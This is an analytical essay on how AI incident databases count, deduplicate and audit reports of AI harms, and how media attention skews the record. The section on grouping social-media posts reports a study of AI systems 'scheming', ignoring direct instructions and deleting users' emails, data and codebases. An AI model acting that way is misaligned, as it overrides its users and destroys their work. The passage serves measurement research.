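A specialised list avoids some of these difficulties. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, usually false citations. Charlotin doesn't need a variant test, because each decision becomes a new entry whether or not anyone knows which tool the lawyer used. This makes the list better suited than AIID to showing how often courts catch this failure. However, it can't include filings whose false citations nobody noticed, and a single filing can lead to a sanction and then an appeal, which raises the question of whether to count one incident or two.

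AIID's eleven cases are a poor measure of how often AI fabricates citations, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. They are better suited to comparing fabricated citations with other kinds of AI failure. Paeth and colleagues see repeated failures as a good reason to build specialised databases, run by people who know the field. Their example is the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which covers synthetic media about politics.

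### One set of events under four rules

An invented example shows how the choice of unit affects a trend. Suppose courts discover fabricated citations in six filings in one year. Three of the lawyers used the same drafting tool, here called DraftPro, and the other three never disclose what they used. Five cases have one litigant on each side, and the sixth is a claim by 41 people against one company. The first case discovered gets seven articles, and the others get one each.

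The following year, courts discover twelve such filings, nine written with DraftPro and three with undisclosed tools. Each case has two litigants, and both count as harmed because they lose time and money while the court sorts out the false citations. The subject is no longer new, so each case attracts one article.

| Unit | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 12 | None |
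| Incidents | 6 | 12 | + 100% |
| Incidents, with variants folded in | 4 | 3 | − 25% |
| People harmed | 52 | 24 | − 54% |

In year one, the three DraftPro filings count as one incident with two variants, and the three undisclosed ones remain separate, which makes four incidents. In year two, all nine DraftPro filings are variants of the year-one incident, so they add nothing to year two's total. The number of people harmed falls because the large group claim happened to come in year one.

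The folded total can also fall when lawyers disclose more. If one of the secretive lawyers in year two admits to using DraftPro, the total drops from three to two, because that case then counts as part of the existing DraftPro incident rather than as a separate one.

The number of people harmed depends on who counts as a victim. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to list courts, clients, parties to the case or the integrity of the legal system as harmed, where the evidence supports it. If each lawyer in year two had one client and only those clients counted, that year's figure would be 12 instead of 24. AIID's field for harmed parties can contain a class such as "parties to legal proceedings" without a number, so an analyst often has to estimate from the reports how many people were harmed.

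### Choosing a unit

The number of reports is useful for studying public attention. McGregor's slides for the NIST workshop fittingly describe AIID's reports as "discussions". In the invented example, the number of reports stayed the same while the number of filings doubled.

Counting variants as part of the original incident is more useful for developers who want to know which kinds of failure to test for. Nine more DraftPro filings don't give them nine new problems to solve, although the inputs and outputs in each variant could be useful test cases. A regulator checking whether existing rules cover every known type of failure could use the same count. Both should look separately at incidents where the tool wasn't disclosed, since some may be variants that nobody can identify.

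An analyst needs to count each event to find out whether a known failure is becoming more common or whether a fix has worked, and folding would hide the answer. Suppose DraftPro's maker announces in June that it has fixed the problem, but courts discover another five fabricated citations by December. The folded total would be the same as if the fix had worked. AIID's variant form has a field for the date, so the information isn't necessarily lost, but editors have to enter the variants before anyone can use the dates.

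The number of people harmed is the best guide to how much compensation or support is needed. Analysts should show very large records separately so that no single record determines the trend. To judge whether a system is becoming riskier to use, they also have to divide harm by a matching unit of exposure. Fabricated citations per thousand filings would work, but people harmed per thousand filings could rise just because more of the cases were group claims.

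Giving every repeated harm its own record also causes problems. If AIID had created a record for each of the roughly 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, the database would now have nearly 10,000 entries, and about four fifths of them would concern that one fault. A researcher browsing the list could easily miss a new kind of failure on another platform, and the editors would have had little time to record it.

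How much detail to keep also depends on a database's purpose. Paeth and colleagues note that reporting systems required to record every harm have the greatest need to handle repeats. A regulator with that duty could store a short entry for each event, with a date, a harm count and a "variant of" link to the first case. Users could then count the repeats as one incident or separately. If someone later found out which tool a lawyer had used, the regulator could change that entry's link without removing the event from the record.

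## Grouping reports by software and measuring the errors

AIM's news supplier handles too many articles for editors to compare by hand, so software decides which ones describe the same event. Researchers who pool several databases or collect social media posts have the same problem. Their programs usually measure how similar two texts are and then apply further rules, because similar texts can describe different events.

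### How software compares texts

A program can turn a text into a list of word weights. A common scheme, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by a factor that is larger for words that appear in few other texts. In a collection full of articles about robotaxis, each "ambulance" therefore adds more weight than each "robotaxi".

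The program then compares the two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine:

*cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))*

The cosine is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Take three invented headlines from a collection of 1,000 reports:

- A: Robotaxi blocks ambulance in Austin
- B: Waymo obstructs ambulance in Austin
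- C: Robotaxi blocks tram in Miami

Suppose "robotaxi", "blocks" and "Waymo" each occur in 100 of the reports and the other words each occur in 10. The program ignores "in". If the factor is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of reports containing the word, the common words get a weight of 1 and the rare ones a weight of 2. The cosine for A and B is then (2×2 + 2×2) / (√10 × √13), or 0.70.

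| Pair | Words in common | Cosine if all words weigh the same | Cosine with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same event) | ambulance, Austin | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A and C (different events) | robotaxi, blocks | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Word weights help little when two journalists use different words for the same incident. "Self-driving cab delays paramedics in Texas capital" has a cosine of 0 with headline A. Embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and programs compare the lists with the same cosine formula.

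Neither method can establish that two reports describe the same event. If a different Waymo blocks a different ambulance in Austin on Friday, the headline could match Monday's word for word. Two accounts of one event can also seem to conflict. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, cite a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline mentions 54 workers treated and another 24 sent to hospital. Both can be true, but a program that required the numbers to match would record two incidents.

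### AIM's four-day window

AIM starts with clusters of articles from Event Registry, a service outside the OECD. Language models pick out the clusters that describe incidents or hazards, and another model summarizes each one from three of its articles, taken from prominent outlets. According to the OECD, the software then finds the ten existing AIM entries whose summaries have the most similar embeddings, and a language model judges whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the cluster becomes a new entry.

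Errors can enter at each step. Event Registry may already have put two events in one cluster. If the right match is only the eleventh closest, AIM does not pass it to the language model, and this becomes more likely as AIM adds similar entries. AIM writes each summary when it adds the entry, so the summary lacks details that emerge later, such as the name of the company that supplied the software.

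The biggest weakness is probably the time limit. AIM collects articles about an event for four days and adds them to its entry. The OECD chose this period to cover the peak of media attention, and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". AIM can still match a late article to the original event, because it also compares the article's cluster with the ten closest entries. But this check seems to fail often, given the OECD's warning, and it failed when AIM recorded the Austin ambulance again after eight weeks. In the invented case of the shopper in Eastholm, four of the five reports appeared more than four days after the first, so AIM could have turned her detention into as many as five entries.

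The OECD's methodology gives no error rate for grouping articles about the same incident. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall for the model that detected AI incidents before November 2024, but those figures measure how well the model recognised sentences about AI incidents, not how accurately articles about the same incident were grouped.

The best evidence of fragmentation comes from Mengesha and colleagues' search of AIM for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Dividing the matching entries by the individual cases that remained after cleaning gives the number of entries per case:

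| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Entries per case | 8 | about 26 | × 3.2 |

The nearly tenfold rise in entries therefore combines a threefold rise in cases with a threefold rise in the number of entries per case. Both factors are very imprecise because there was only one case in 2024. The topic is also probably among the worst for AIM, since lawsuits over chatbots and suicide stay in the news for months. The 74 entries removed for 2025 include both composites and duplicates, without separate figures, so we don't know how many resulted from the four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues do think the window has a real effect on AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years later.

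Software can also remove composite narratives before it groups anything. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *RiskNet*, a dataset drawn from multilingual news. They group an article only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, and they set aside commentary and policy discussion for separate analysis. Their program also considers many more candidates than AIM's. For each report, it retrieves the 150 closest by full text and the 150 closest by extracted details, such as the actors, cause and result. A trained classifier then estimates whether each pair describes the same incident. They chose 150 because even large incidents in AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 or 50 reports. AIM's limit of ten applies to whole entries instead of single reports, so it is less restrictive than it looks.

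### Pooling three databases

Allmendinger and colleagues had to group records that AIID, AIAAIC and AIM had already created. Ten thousand records form about 50 million pairs, too many for a language model to judge one at a time, so the researchers used a cheap test to find plausible matches and a language model to decide on them:

1. Records that cite the same article or the same AIID number go together.
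2. Software forms clusters of records dated within 45 days of each other, with a TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.2 between their titles and summaries.
3. A language model divides each cluster into incidents. Its instructions are to join records of the same occurrence, of one continuous episode by the same system and actor, or of a response to either. It should keep apart separate occurrences of the same kind, articles about trends, and similar harms by different actors.
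4. The model may not merge two AIID or AIAAIC records at this point, because human editors have already treated them as separate. It examines such pairs individually if their cosine is at least 0.3. It also examines groups from different clusters that may belong together.
5. Whenever the model judges one of these pairs to be the same incident, it repeats the judgement twice without access to the first answer, and the majority decides.

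A cosine threshold of 0.2 is very low. Headlines A and C, about an ambulance in Austin and a tram in Miami, would just reach it. This does little harm because the language model can still separate them, whereas a pair that scores below the threshold may never reach the model.

The 45-day limit is more likely to cause missed merges. AIM's two entries on the Austin ambulance are dated about eight weeks apart, so the clustering step would not connect them. They could still be merged if each cites an article that also appears in AIID's record. Entries on an incident that neither AIID nor AIAAIC covered could not be merged this way.

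Allmendinger and colleagues checked their language model against a human coder on 100 incidents and found very close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test covered labels such as the type of risk and the organisation involved, but not the grouping of reports, so nobody knows how far their total of 9,001 incidents is from the true number of separate events in the three databases.

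### Similar events that chain together

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used software to group reports from social media. They searched posts on X that included screenshots or links to conversations with AI systems. They looked for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. From about 3.4 million posts, language models selected 895 with clear evidence of such behaviour. Many described the same events, so the researchers grouped them in three stages.

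| Stage | Rule for joining | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Before grouping | None | 895 |
| Similar wording | Average TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.45 | 809 |
| Same product and same type of action | Dates within 60 days and an average cosine of at least 0.15 | 690 |
| Review of groups with three or more posts | Case by case | 698 |

The rule about products and actions catches posts that describe one event in very different words, but it can also chain separate events together. If the program joins a December post to a January post and the January post to a March post, all three go into one group, although the December and March posts are more than 60 days apart. Six posts about the AI model Claude deleting data, each from a different user with a different problem, were chained into one incident spanning 67 days until the review separated them.

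The review also introduced errors. It split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. By the study's own descriptions, two of those posts concern the loss of the same database, two concern the same erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several products. The correct count is therefore two, so the review's count of five was further off than the software's count of one. The study describes this stage as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so a language model seems to have done at least part of it. Groups of two posts received no review, so any wrong merges among them remain.

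Nine widely discussed events account for 152 of the 197 posts that grouping removed from the count as duplicates. One of these events, in which an AI agent deleted a user's emails, produced 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers were therefore right to concentrate their checking on the large groups, even if the checking was imperfect.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the month beginning 12 October 2025 to 319 in the month ending 12 March 2026. Posts that passed the initial screening, which include many weak or irrelevant ones, rose only 1.7-fold. Grouping errors are unlikely to explain the difference, because about 200 of the last month's 319 incidents would have to be duplicates to bring the growth down to 1.7-fold. The researchers suggest other explanations, including more capable models, wider use of AI agents and a greater readiness to post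 evidence. They can't tell these apart because they don't know how many interactions took place without the reported behaviour.

### Suggesting matches to an editor

Software can also help a human editor search for an earlier record. Russo and colleagues tested this on an October 2024 copy of AIID, which contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. For each report, a program ranked the existing incidents by similarity. The researchers trained the neural models on three quarters of the data and tested all the methods on 475 other reports, which AIID's editors had already matched to the correct incidents.

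| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25, a standard search formula based on word weights | 58.4% |
| BM25 with machine-generated search queries | 70.4% |
| Two models that read the report and the incident together | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three embedding models | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best embedding model included the correct incident among its first three suggestions for 98.2% of the 475 test reports when it used both title and text, missing about nine. With titles alone, it reached only 77.2%. Editors who search by headline would therefore miss many matches that a comparison of full texts would find.

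The test is easier than an editor's real job. Every test report belonged to an incident already in AIID, so the program never had to recognise a new event. Given a report of a new event, it would still produce a ranked list, and someone would have to notice that none of the suggestions fits. The training data probably also contained other reports on many of the same incidents, which would make the test reports easier to match. The results are good evidence that embeddings can find the right record when one exists, but they don't show that software could decide unaided when to create a new one.

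### Auditing a grouping

To measure the errors in a grouping, an auditor needs a sample of reports that people have carefully sorted into events. The auditor lists every possible pair of reports in the sample and calculates two shares:

*pairwise precision = correctly joined pairs / all pairs the software joined*

*pairwise recall = correctly joined pairs / all pairs that belong together*

Wrong merges lower precision, and missed merges lower recall. Suppose reports 1 to 4 describe one event and reports 5 and 6 another, but the software groups 1, 2 and 3 together and 4, 5 and 6 together. Seven pairs belong together: six from the first event and one from the second. The software joined six pairs, four of them correctly (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 5–6). Precision is therefore 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 4/7, or 57%, even though the software found the correct number of incidents, two.

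An auditor shouldn't choose pairs entirely at random. A thousand reports, four on each of 250 incidents, form 499,500 pairs, and in only 1,500 of these do both reports describe the same incident. A random sample of 300 pairs would contain about one match on average. Overall accuracy is also useless here, because software that never grouped any reports together would still classify about 99.7% of pairs correctly.

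A better way to estimate precision is to draw a random sample of the pairs that the software joined. For recall, the auditor can choose some incidents, search thoroughly for every report on them, and check how many of those reports the software grouped together. The search must extend well beyond the software's time window. An audit of AIM that looked only at the first four days of coverage would miss the errors that the window causes.

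Pairwise measures give large incidents far more weight than small ones. The 112 posts about the deleted emails form 6,216 pairs, while an incident with two posts forms one. A program could score very well by grouping a few famous events correctly and still make hundreds of mistakes on small ones. Anyone who wants to correct a total should therefore also count how many incidents the software split and how many it joined.

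### A nearly correct total with 25 errors

Suppose there are 100 true incidents. The software splits 15 of them into two records each and wrongly joins 20 others into ten records. It handles the remaining 65 correctly.

| | True incidents | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly grouped | 65 | 65 |
| Split in two | 15 | 30 |
| Wrongly joined in pairs | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 105 |

The total is only 5% too high, because the 15 missed merges and ten wrong merges mostly cancel out. But the software still made 25 errors, which affect the records of 35 of the 100 incidents. Of the 105 records, 40 don't correspond one-to-one with an incident.

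An audit would reveal the wrong splits and merges. Suppose each of the 100 incidents has four reports, so that 600 pairs of reports belong together. Splitting an incident into two records with two reports each breaks four of its six pairs, so the 15 splits lose 60 pairs and leave 540. Each of the 10 wrong merges combines two incidents and creates 16 false pairs, for a total of 160. The software therefore finds 540 of the 600 correct pairs, a recall of 90%, and 540 of the 700 pairs it groups together are correct, a precision of 77%.

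The same approach can correct the total in a database too large to check completely. An auditor draws a random sample of records, searches the whole database for others on the same events, and gives each sampled record a score:

- 1 if the record covers one incident and no other record covers it
- ½ if it is one of two records for the same incident
- 2 if it combines two incidents that have no other records

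Multiplying the average score by the number of records gives an estimate of the number of incidents. In the example, 65 records score 1, 30 score ½ and 10 score 2, so the scores add up to 100, the true number. Scoring a sample of a few hundred records would give only an approximate answer, but would be much better than assuming the errors cancel.

### What drug-safety databases have measured

Drug regulators have worked on the problem of duplicate reports for many years. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, holds 44 million reports from 160 countries. A doctor, a patient and a drug company may all report the same case, and a follow-up report may arrive without a link to the original. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) tests a new program for finding such duplicates.

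The program compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and one broad category of side effect. It then scores how well they match on details such as the patient's age and sex, the dates, the drugs and the side effects. A match on a rare drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol, just as "ambulance" counted for more than "robotaxi" in the headlines above. The researchers measured precision by checking a random sample of the pairs the program flagged, and recall by using five sets of known duplicates.

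| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| New program, vaccines | 92% | 80% to 85% |
| New program, other drugs | 54% | 40% to 86% |
| Older program | 41% | 24% to 53% |

Even after years of development, 46% of the drug pairs that the new program flagged were not duplicates. A database that automatically merged every flagged pair would lose many real cases. Recall for drugs was more than twice as high on some sets of known duplicates as on others, so a single test can give a misleading estimate of how many duplicates remain.

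The older program had particular trouble with vaccination campaigns, in which many people of similar ages receive the same vaccine within a few days. Reports from these campaigns look alike even though they concern different patients. Waves of near-identical scams or court filings create a similar problem for AI incident databases.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI incidents. VigiBase's reports have standard fields for drugs and side effects, which makes them easier to compare than news articles, but they lack the names and detailed circumstances that journalists usually provide. AI incident databases could still copy the method by publishing precision and recall separately for different kinds of incident and source.

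### How longer coverage creates a false trend

If a database duplicates the same proportion of its incidents every year, its totals are too high but their growth rate is correct. If the proportion changes, it creates a false trend. Longer news coverage can change the proportion because the software may create a second record each time a lawsuit, hearing or anniversary brings an old incident back into the news.

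Suppose 100 incidents occur each year and the software fails to recognise half of the old incidents that return to the news after its window closes. In year two, more victims sue and more regulators investigate, so old incidents return to the news four times as often.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Returns to the news after the window | 20 | 80 |
| Returns that become new records | 10 | 40 |
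| Recorded count | 110 | 140 |

The recorded count rises by 27% even though incidents did not become more frequent. If coverage then stayed at the higher level, the count would remain at 140 and the false growth would stop. The example assumes for simplicity that incidents return to the news in the year they occur. In practice, a lawsuit may come a year or two later, and a database that dates new records by news coverage will then also put the duplicate in the wrong year.

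Drug-safety data suggest that cases that get more attention are also duplicated more often. According to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, about 2.5% of the World Health Organization's reports from 2000 to 2010 that had enough information to check were duplicates. The share was 5% for fatal cases and 11% for cases from the scientific literature, which many organisations read and report independently. News coverage of AI may not follow the same pattern, but the increase from eight to about 26 AIM entries per chatbot case is consistent with it.

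When software wrongly merges reports of separate incidents, the database can understate an increase in incidents. As similar incidents become more common, more of them fall within the same time window, and the number of pairs that the software might confuse grows roughly with the square of the number of incidents. Fifty similar incidents form 1,225 pairs and 100 form 4,950. If the software wrongly joins the same share of these pairs each year, doubling the incidents roughly quadruples the wrongly joined pairs.

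Because the two effects can partly offset each other, an analyst who wants to correct a trend needs to audit separate samples from the beginning and the end of the series. Running the same software over all the years also helps. The OECD is reprocessing its entries from before November 2024 with its current method, which should make the series more consistent but won't remove duplicates that the method itself creates.

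### Whether to keep doubtful records apart

Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart in uncertain cases, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is good advice for an archive. An engineer looking for new kinds of failure would much rather read a duplicate, which is easy to recognise, than miss an incident that was wrongly merged into another.

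The rule is less suitable for a total, because it resolves every doubt toward a higher count. Suppose a database has 200 doubtful pairs of records, and careful research would show that 120 pairs describe one event each and 80 describe two. The true number of incidents is then 120 + 160, or 280.

| Rule | Incidents counted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all pairs apart | 400 | + 120 |
| Merge all pairs | 200 | − 80 |
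| Count each pair as 1.4 incidents | 280 | None |

Here, keeping the records apart gives the worst total. If only 60 of the 200 pairs were duplicates, merging them all would give an error of −140, which is worse than the +60 from keeping them apart. Merging is the better of the two simple rules when more than half of the doubtful pairs are duplicates, and only an audit can establish whether they are.

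Duplicates also distort percentages. Famous companies get longer coverage, so their incidents are more likely to have several records, and leaving duplicates in exaggerates those companies' share of the total. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study of the US drug regulator's database, found that duplicate reports often disagree on important details, which makes them hard to identify. It still concluded that, for statistical analysis, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in.

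A database can keep doubtful records separate and still give a good total if it links them as possible duplicates. In the example, suppose an auditor checks a random 50 of the 200 linked pairs and finds that 30 are duplicates. The other pairs can stay as they are, with each counted as 1.4 incidents in the total. The range from 200 to 400 shows how much the total depends on the unresolved pairs.

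## How media attention and reporters' incentives shape the record

Even a database with no duplicates or wrong merges would contain only reported harms. Whether a harm is reported depends on its victims, journalists, the volunteers who submit articles and the company behind the system. If their habits change from one year to the next, the count can change even if AI systems cause the same amount of harm.

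### Six filters between a harm and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Filter | A harm passes if | A harm that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm occurred | A job applicant never learns that a fairer system would have given her an interview |
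| Attribution | Someone recognises the AI system's part in it | A fraud victim assumes that a human mimic made the call |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A shop deletes its camera footage after a week |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A settlement forbids the victim to talk to the press |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No volunteer reads the local paper that ran the story |
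| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a trend and no specific event |

The reporting probability is the product of the six filters' pass rates. Each filter's pass rate is the share of harms reaching it that get through. If each filter passes half, the database records (½)⁶, or about 1.6%, of all harms.

A change in any one filter changes the total by the same proportion. If newspapers hire more technology reporters and the disclosure rate rises from 50% to 75%, the database records 234 of the 10,000 harms, and the count rises by half even though the number of harms has not changed.

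Public attention can also raise the pass rates of several filters at once. After a widely reported voice-cloning scam, families are quicker to suspect a synthetic voice, more of them save the recording, reporters return their calls, and volunteers look for similar cases. If all six rates rise from 50% to 60%, the database records 4.7% of harms and the count triples to 467.

A low reporting probability does not distort a trend if the probability stays constant. A database that records 1.6% of harms every year misses most of them but grows at the same rate as the harms, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust comparisons over time more than absolute numbers. But the filters probably don't stay constant. AIM, for example, receives only news events that involve AI concepts, according to the OECD. Journalists now readily use "AI" for systems they might once have called algorithms or software,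 so more harms can pass the attribution filter than ten years ago.

Databases also differ in which events they count. The OECD's AIM entries for 22 October 2026 include, as an AI incident, Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres that ran AI services. AIID's editors would probably reject them because AI was only the target.

### A fatal crash and an unfair credit score

Mengesha and colleagues give a fatal autonomous-vehicle collision, which a regulator then investigates, as an example of a harm likely to reach a database. Their example of a harm unlikely to be included is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the harm, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

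Invented pass rates show how far apart two such harms can end up:

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi collision | Unfair credit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10% |
| Attribution | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 5% |
| Capture | 90% | 20% |
| Scope | 100% | 80% |
| All six | 81% | 0.008% |

In a year with 100 such collisions and 100,000 unfair credit decisions, the database would contain about 81 collisions and eight credit decisions. Someone comparing these totals would think the collisions were about ten times as common, when the credit decisions were a thousand times as common.

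Mengesha and colleagues place between these extremes harms that someone detects and records but that then meet an obstacle. Examples are algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit, failures that academics find in surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons. Deliberate misuse is especially hard to count because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks usually go unreported.

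The true rates are unknown, but Mengesha and colleagues make a rough estimate for one harm by applying OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. They estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIID contains six individual cases from that year, or 1.5 per million such conversations. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, and the ones that did were much more likely to be reported in a newspaper. Even so, a very common harm can be almost absent from an incident database.

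Victims' resources also affect what gets recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines a case in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female high school students circulated in 2023. The police recovered none of the images. But parents wrote to one another, held meetings and pressed the school to act, and the local council acknowledged the case. British outlets then covered the story. AIID's record includes 21 reports tagged as responses. If the same thing happened at a school whose parents had less free time, or if the coverage was in a language that few AIID contributors read, the database might well have no record of it.

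### What journalists choose to cover

News organisations prefer surprising or controversial events, as Richards and colleagues point out, and their interests change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), an analysis by three students published on AIID's blog, traced these changes in AIID's collection. The students used software to turn each report into a list of numbers and group similar reports. From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars formed some of the most prominent groups. Reports about robots then declined, while predictive policing and other uses with wide social effects became more prominent. From 2023, ChatGPT, deepfakes and image generators attracted much of the attention.

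Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus. That is plausible, but fewer robot accidents would have produced the same decline, and the two explanations can't be distinguished using news reports alone.

They also found that AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attributed to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. This affects the figures in TIME, because Booth measures growth from 2022. If that year's total was 20% too low, incidents rose 1.8-fold by 2024 instead of 2.25-fold, or 34% a year instead of 50%. AIID's editors may have filled part of the gap since then, so the correction could be smaller. An analyst can check how much the starting year matters by also calculating growth from 2021.

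This evidence fits Atherton's view that the rise partly reflects closer scrutiny, but it doesn't show how much of the rise scrutiny explains. Atherton also told Booth that all reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the AI harms people experience, and that some of the harms journalists cover never reach AIID.

Media attention can also fade as a type of incident becomes familiar. The first lawyer to cite AI-invented cases made international news, but the five-hundredth may get only a paragraph in a legal newsletter. Booth quotes Atherton's concern that existing harms could become "part of the background noise". Reports of discrimination by AI systems fell in 2025, but readers can't tell from the count alone whether the systems discriminated less or editors lost interest.

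When a harm is very common, journalists can cover it as a whole but can't report each instance. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, which is more than the total number of reports AIID had collected since 2018. For harms on this scale, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead of incident reports.

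### Shares of coverage

One way to set aside the general growth of interest in AI is to look at each topic's share of the coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) does this for AIM, sorting the media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a declining share, and others attract attention intermittently.

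If newspapers double their coverage of every kind of AI harm, all 14 shares stay the same, so this method removes growth that affects all themes equally. But the shares have to add up to 100%, and a surge in one theme pushes the others down:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake entries | 300 | 2,000 | × 6.7 |
| Privacy entries | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| All other entries | 600 | 850 | × 1.4 |
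| Privacy as a share of the total | 10% | 5% | × 0.5 |

In this invented example, privacy coverage rises by half while its share halves. A declining share therefore means that coverage of a theme grew more slowly than coverage of the rest. It doesn't mean that the harm became rarer, or even that journalists wrote less about it. The shares are most useful for finding out which themes the public hears about, and most of the harm may occur in others.

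### Famous companies and English-language news

Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents that AIID held in March 2025. In 35% of them, the developer or deployer was one of 16 large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to stock-market filings. This share is less representative of the databases as a whole, because the matching left out private companies, individuals and governments. Those five companies' matched incidents make up about 16% of the 9,001 that the researchers collected.

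Google and Meta have billions of users, so their systems have more chances to cause harm than those of a small firm. Neither percentage therefore proves that the databases favour famous names. But fame does make coverage more likely, since journalists often ignore an error by an unknown supplier that they would report if Google had made it. Allmendinger and colleagues accept that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

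How well known a company is also affects whether it gets blamed for an incident. More than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton explained that when a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, articles name Meta but usually not the tool that the scammers used. The incident is then counted against Meta but not against the tool's maker. Atherton and McGregor warn in AIID's guide that each company's count reflects current tagging practice and may change after editors clean up old records. Ranking companies by incident count is therefore a poor way to judge whose products are most dangerous.

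The language of the sources also limits the record. Richards and colleagues found that submissions to AIID came almost exclusively from English-language media. This may have improved a little, as Mengesha and colleagues learned that some contributors now use language models and Google Translate to find articles in other languages. AIM has wider coverage, and the OECD lets users filter its entries by Arabic, English, French or German. If these are the only languages that AIM processes, it will miss any harm reported only in Hindi or Portuguese newspapers.

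Searching more sources raises the count. If a database that records 400 incidents a year starts monitoring Spanish-language news and finds 80 more, its total rises by 20%, even though such harms were already occurring in Mexico and Spain. An analyst can keep yearly totals comparable by leaving out incidents known only from the new sources, at least until those sources have been monitored for several years.

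### Who submits the reports

AIID depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who sent in 84% of all submissions, an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent in the remaining 934. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active submitters are current or former AIID editors, so some people both find the articles and decide which ones qualify.

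With so few people involved, one person's interests can shape a whole category. AIID had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to locate gunfire. Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The count could therefore reflect those editors' interest in ShotSpotter rather than a higher failure rate than other police technology.

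Some contributors may be campaigning about a particular harm, while others may be doing research or simply passing on what they read. AIID also ranks contributors on a public leaderboard, which gives them credit for unpaid work. If a ranking is based on the number of reports, the quickest way to climb it is to collect articles about events that are already famous. Finding a case in a local paper that the database lacks takes much longer and earns no more points. A ranking by new incidents would reward that search better, but it would also give people a reason to present one event as two. It is unclear how much the leaderboard affects what people submit.

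Richards and colleagues report that a single prolific submitter often adds most of AIID's reports on an incident, so the number of reports is not a good measure of public interest. AIID's founders once hoped it would be, and Richards and colleagues had expected many people to submit articles about the incidents that interested them. One prolific submitter told them that the search ended when new articles stopped offering anything new or interesting, or when time ran out.

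Five hundred newspapers might print the same agency story about a chatbot's offensive joke, while 30 outlets each investigate a different aspect of a faulty welfare algorithm. If the submitter saves five articles about the joke and 15 about the algorithm, the algorithm incident will have three times as many reports despite receiving far less coverage.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. AIID had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025, or 4.9 per incident. By mid-2026 it held about 1,460 incidents and, by McGregor's count, 6,173 reports, so the roughly 500 incidents added in between came with fewer than three new reports each. The public could have been losing interest in AI failures, but editors could just as easily have spent their time on new incidents instead of collecting more articles about each one. The newest incidents also had less time to attract follow-up stories.

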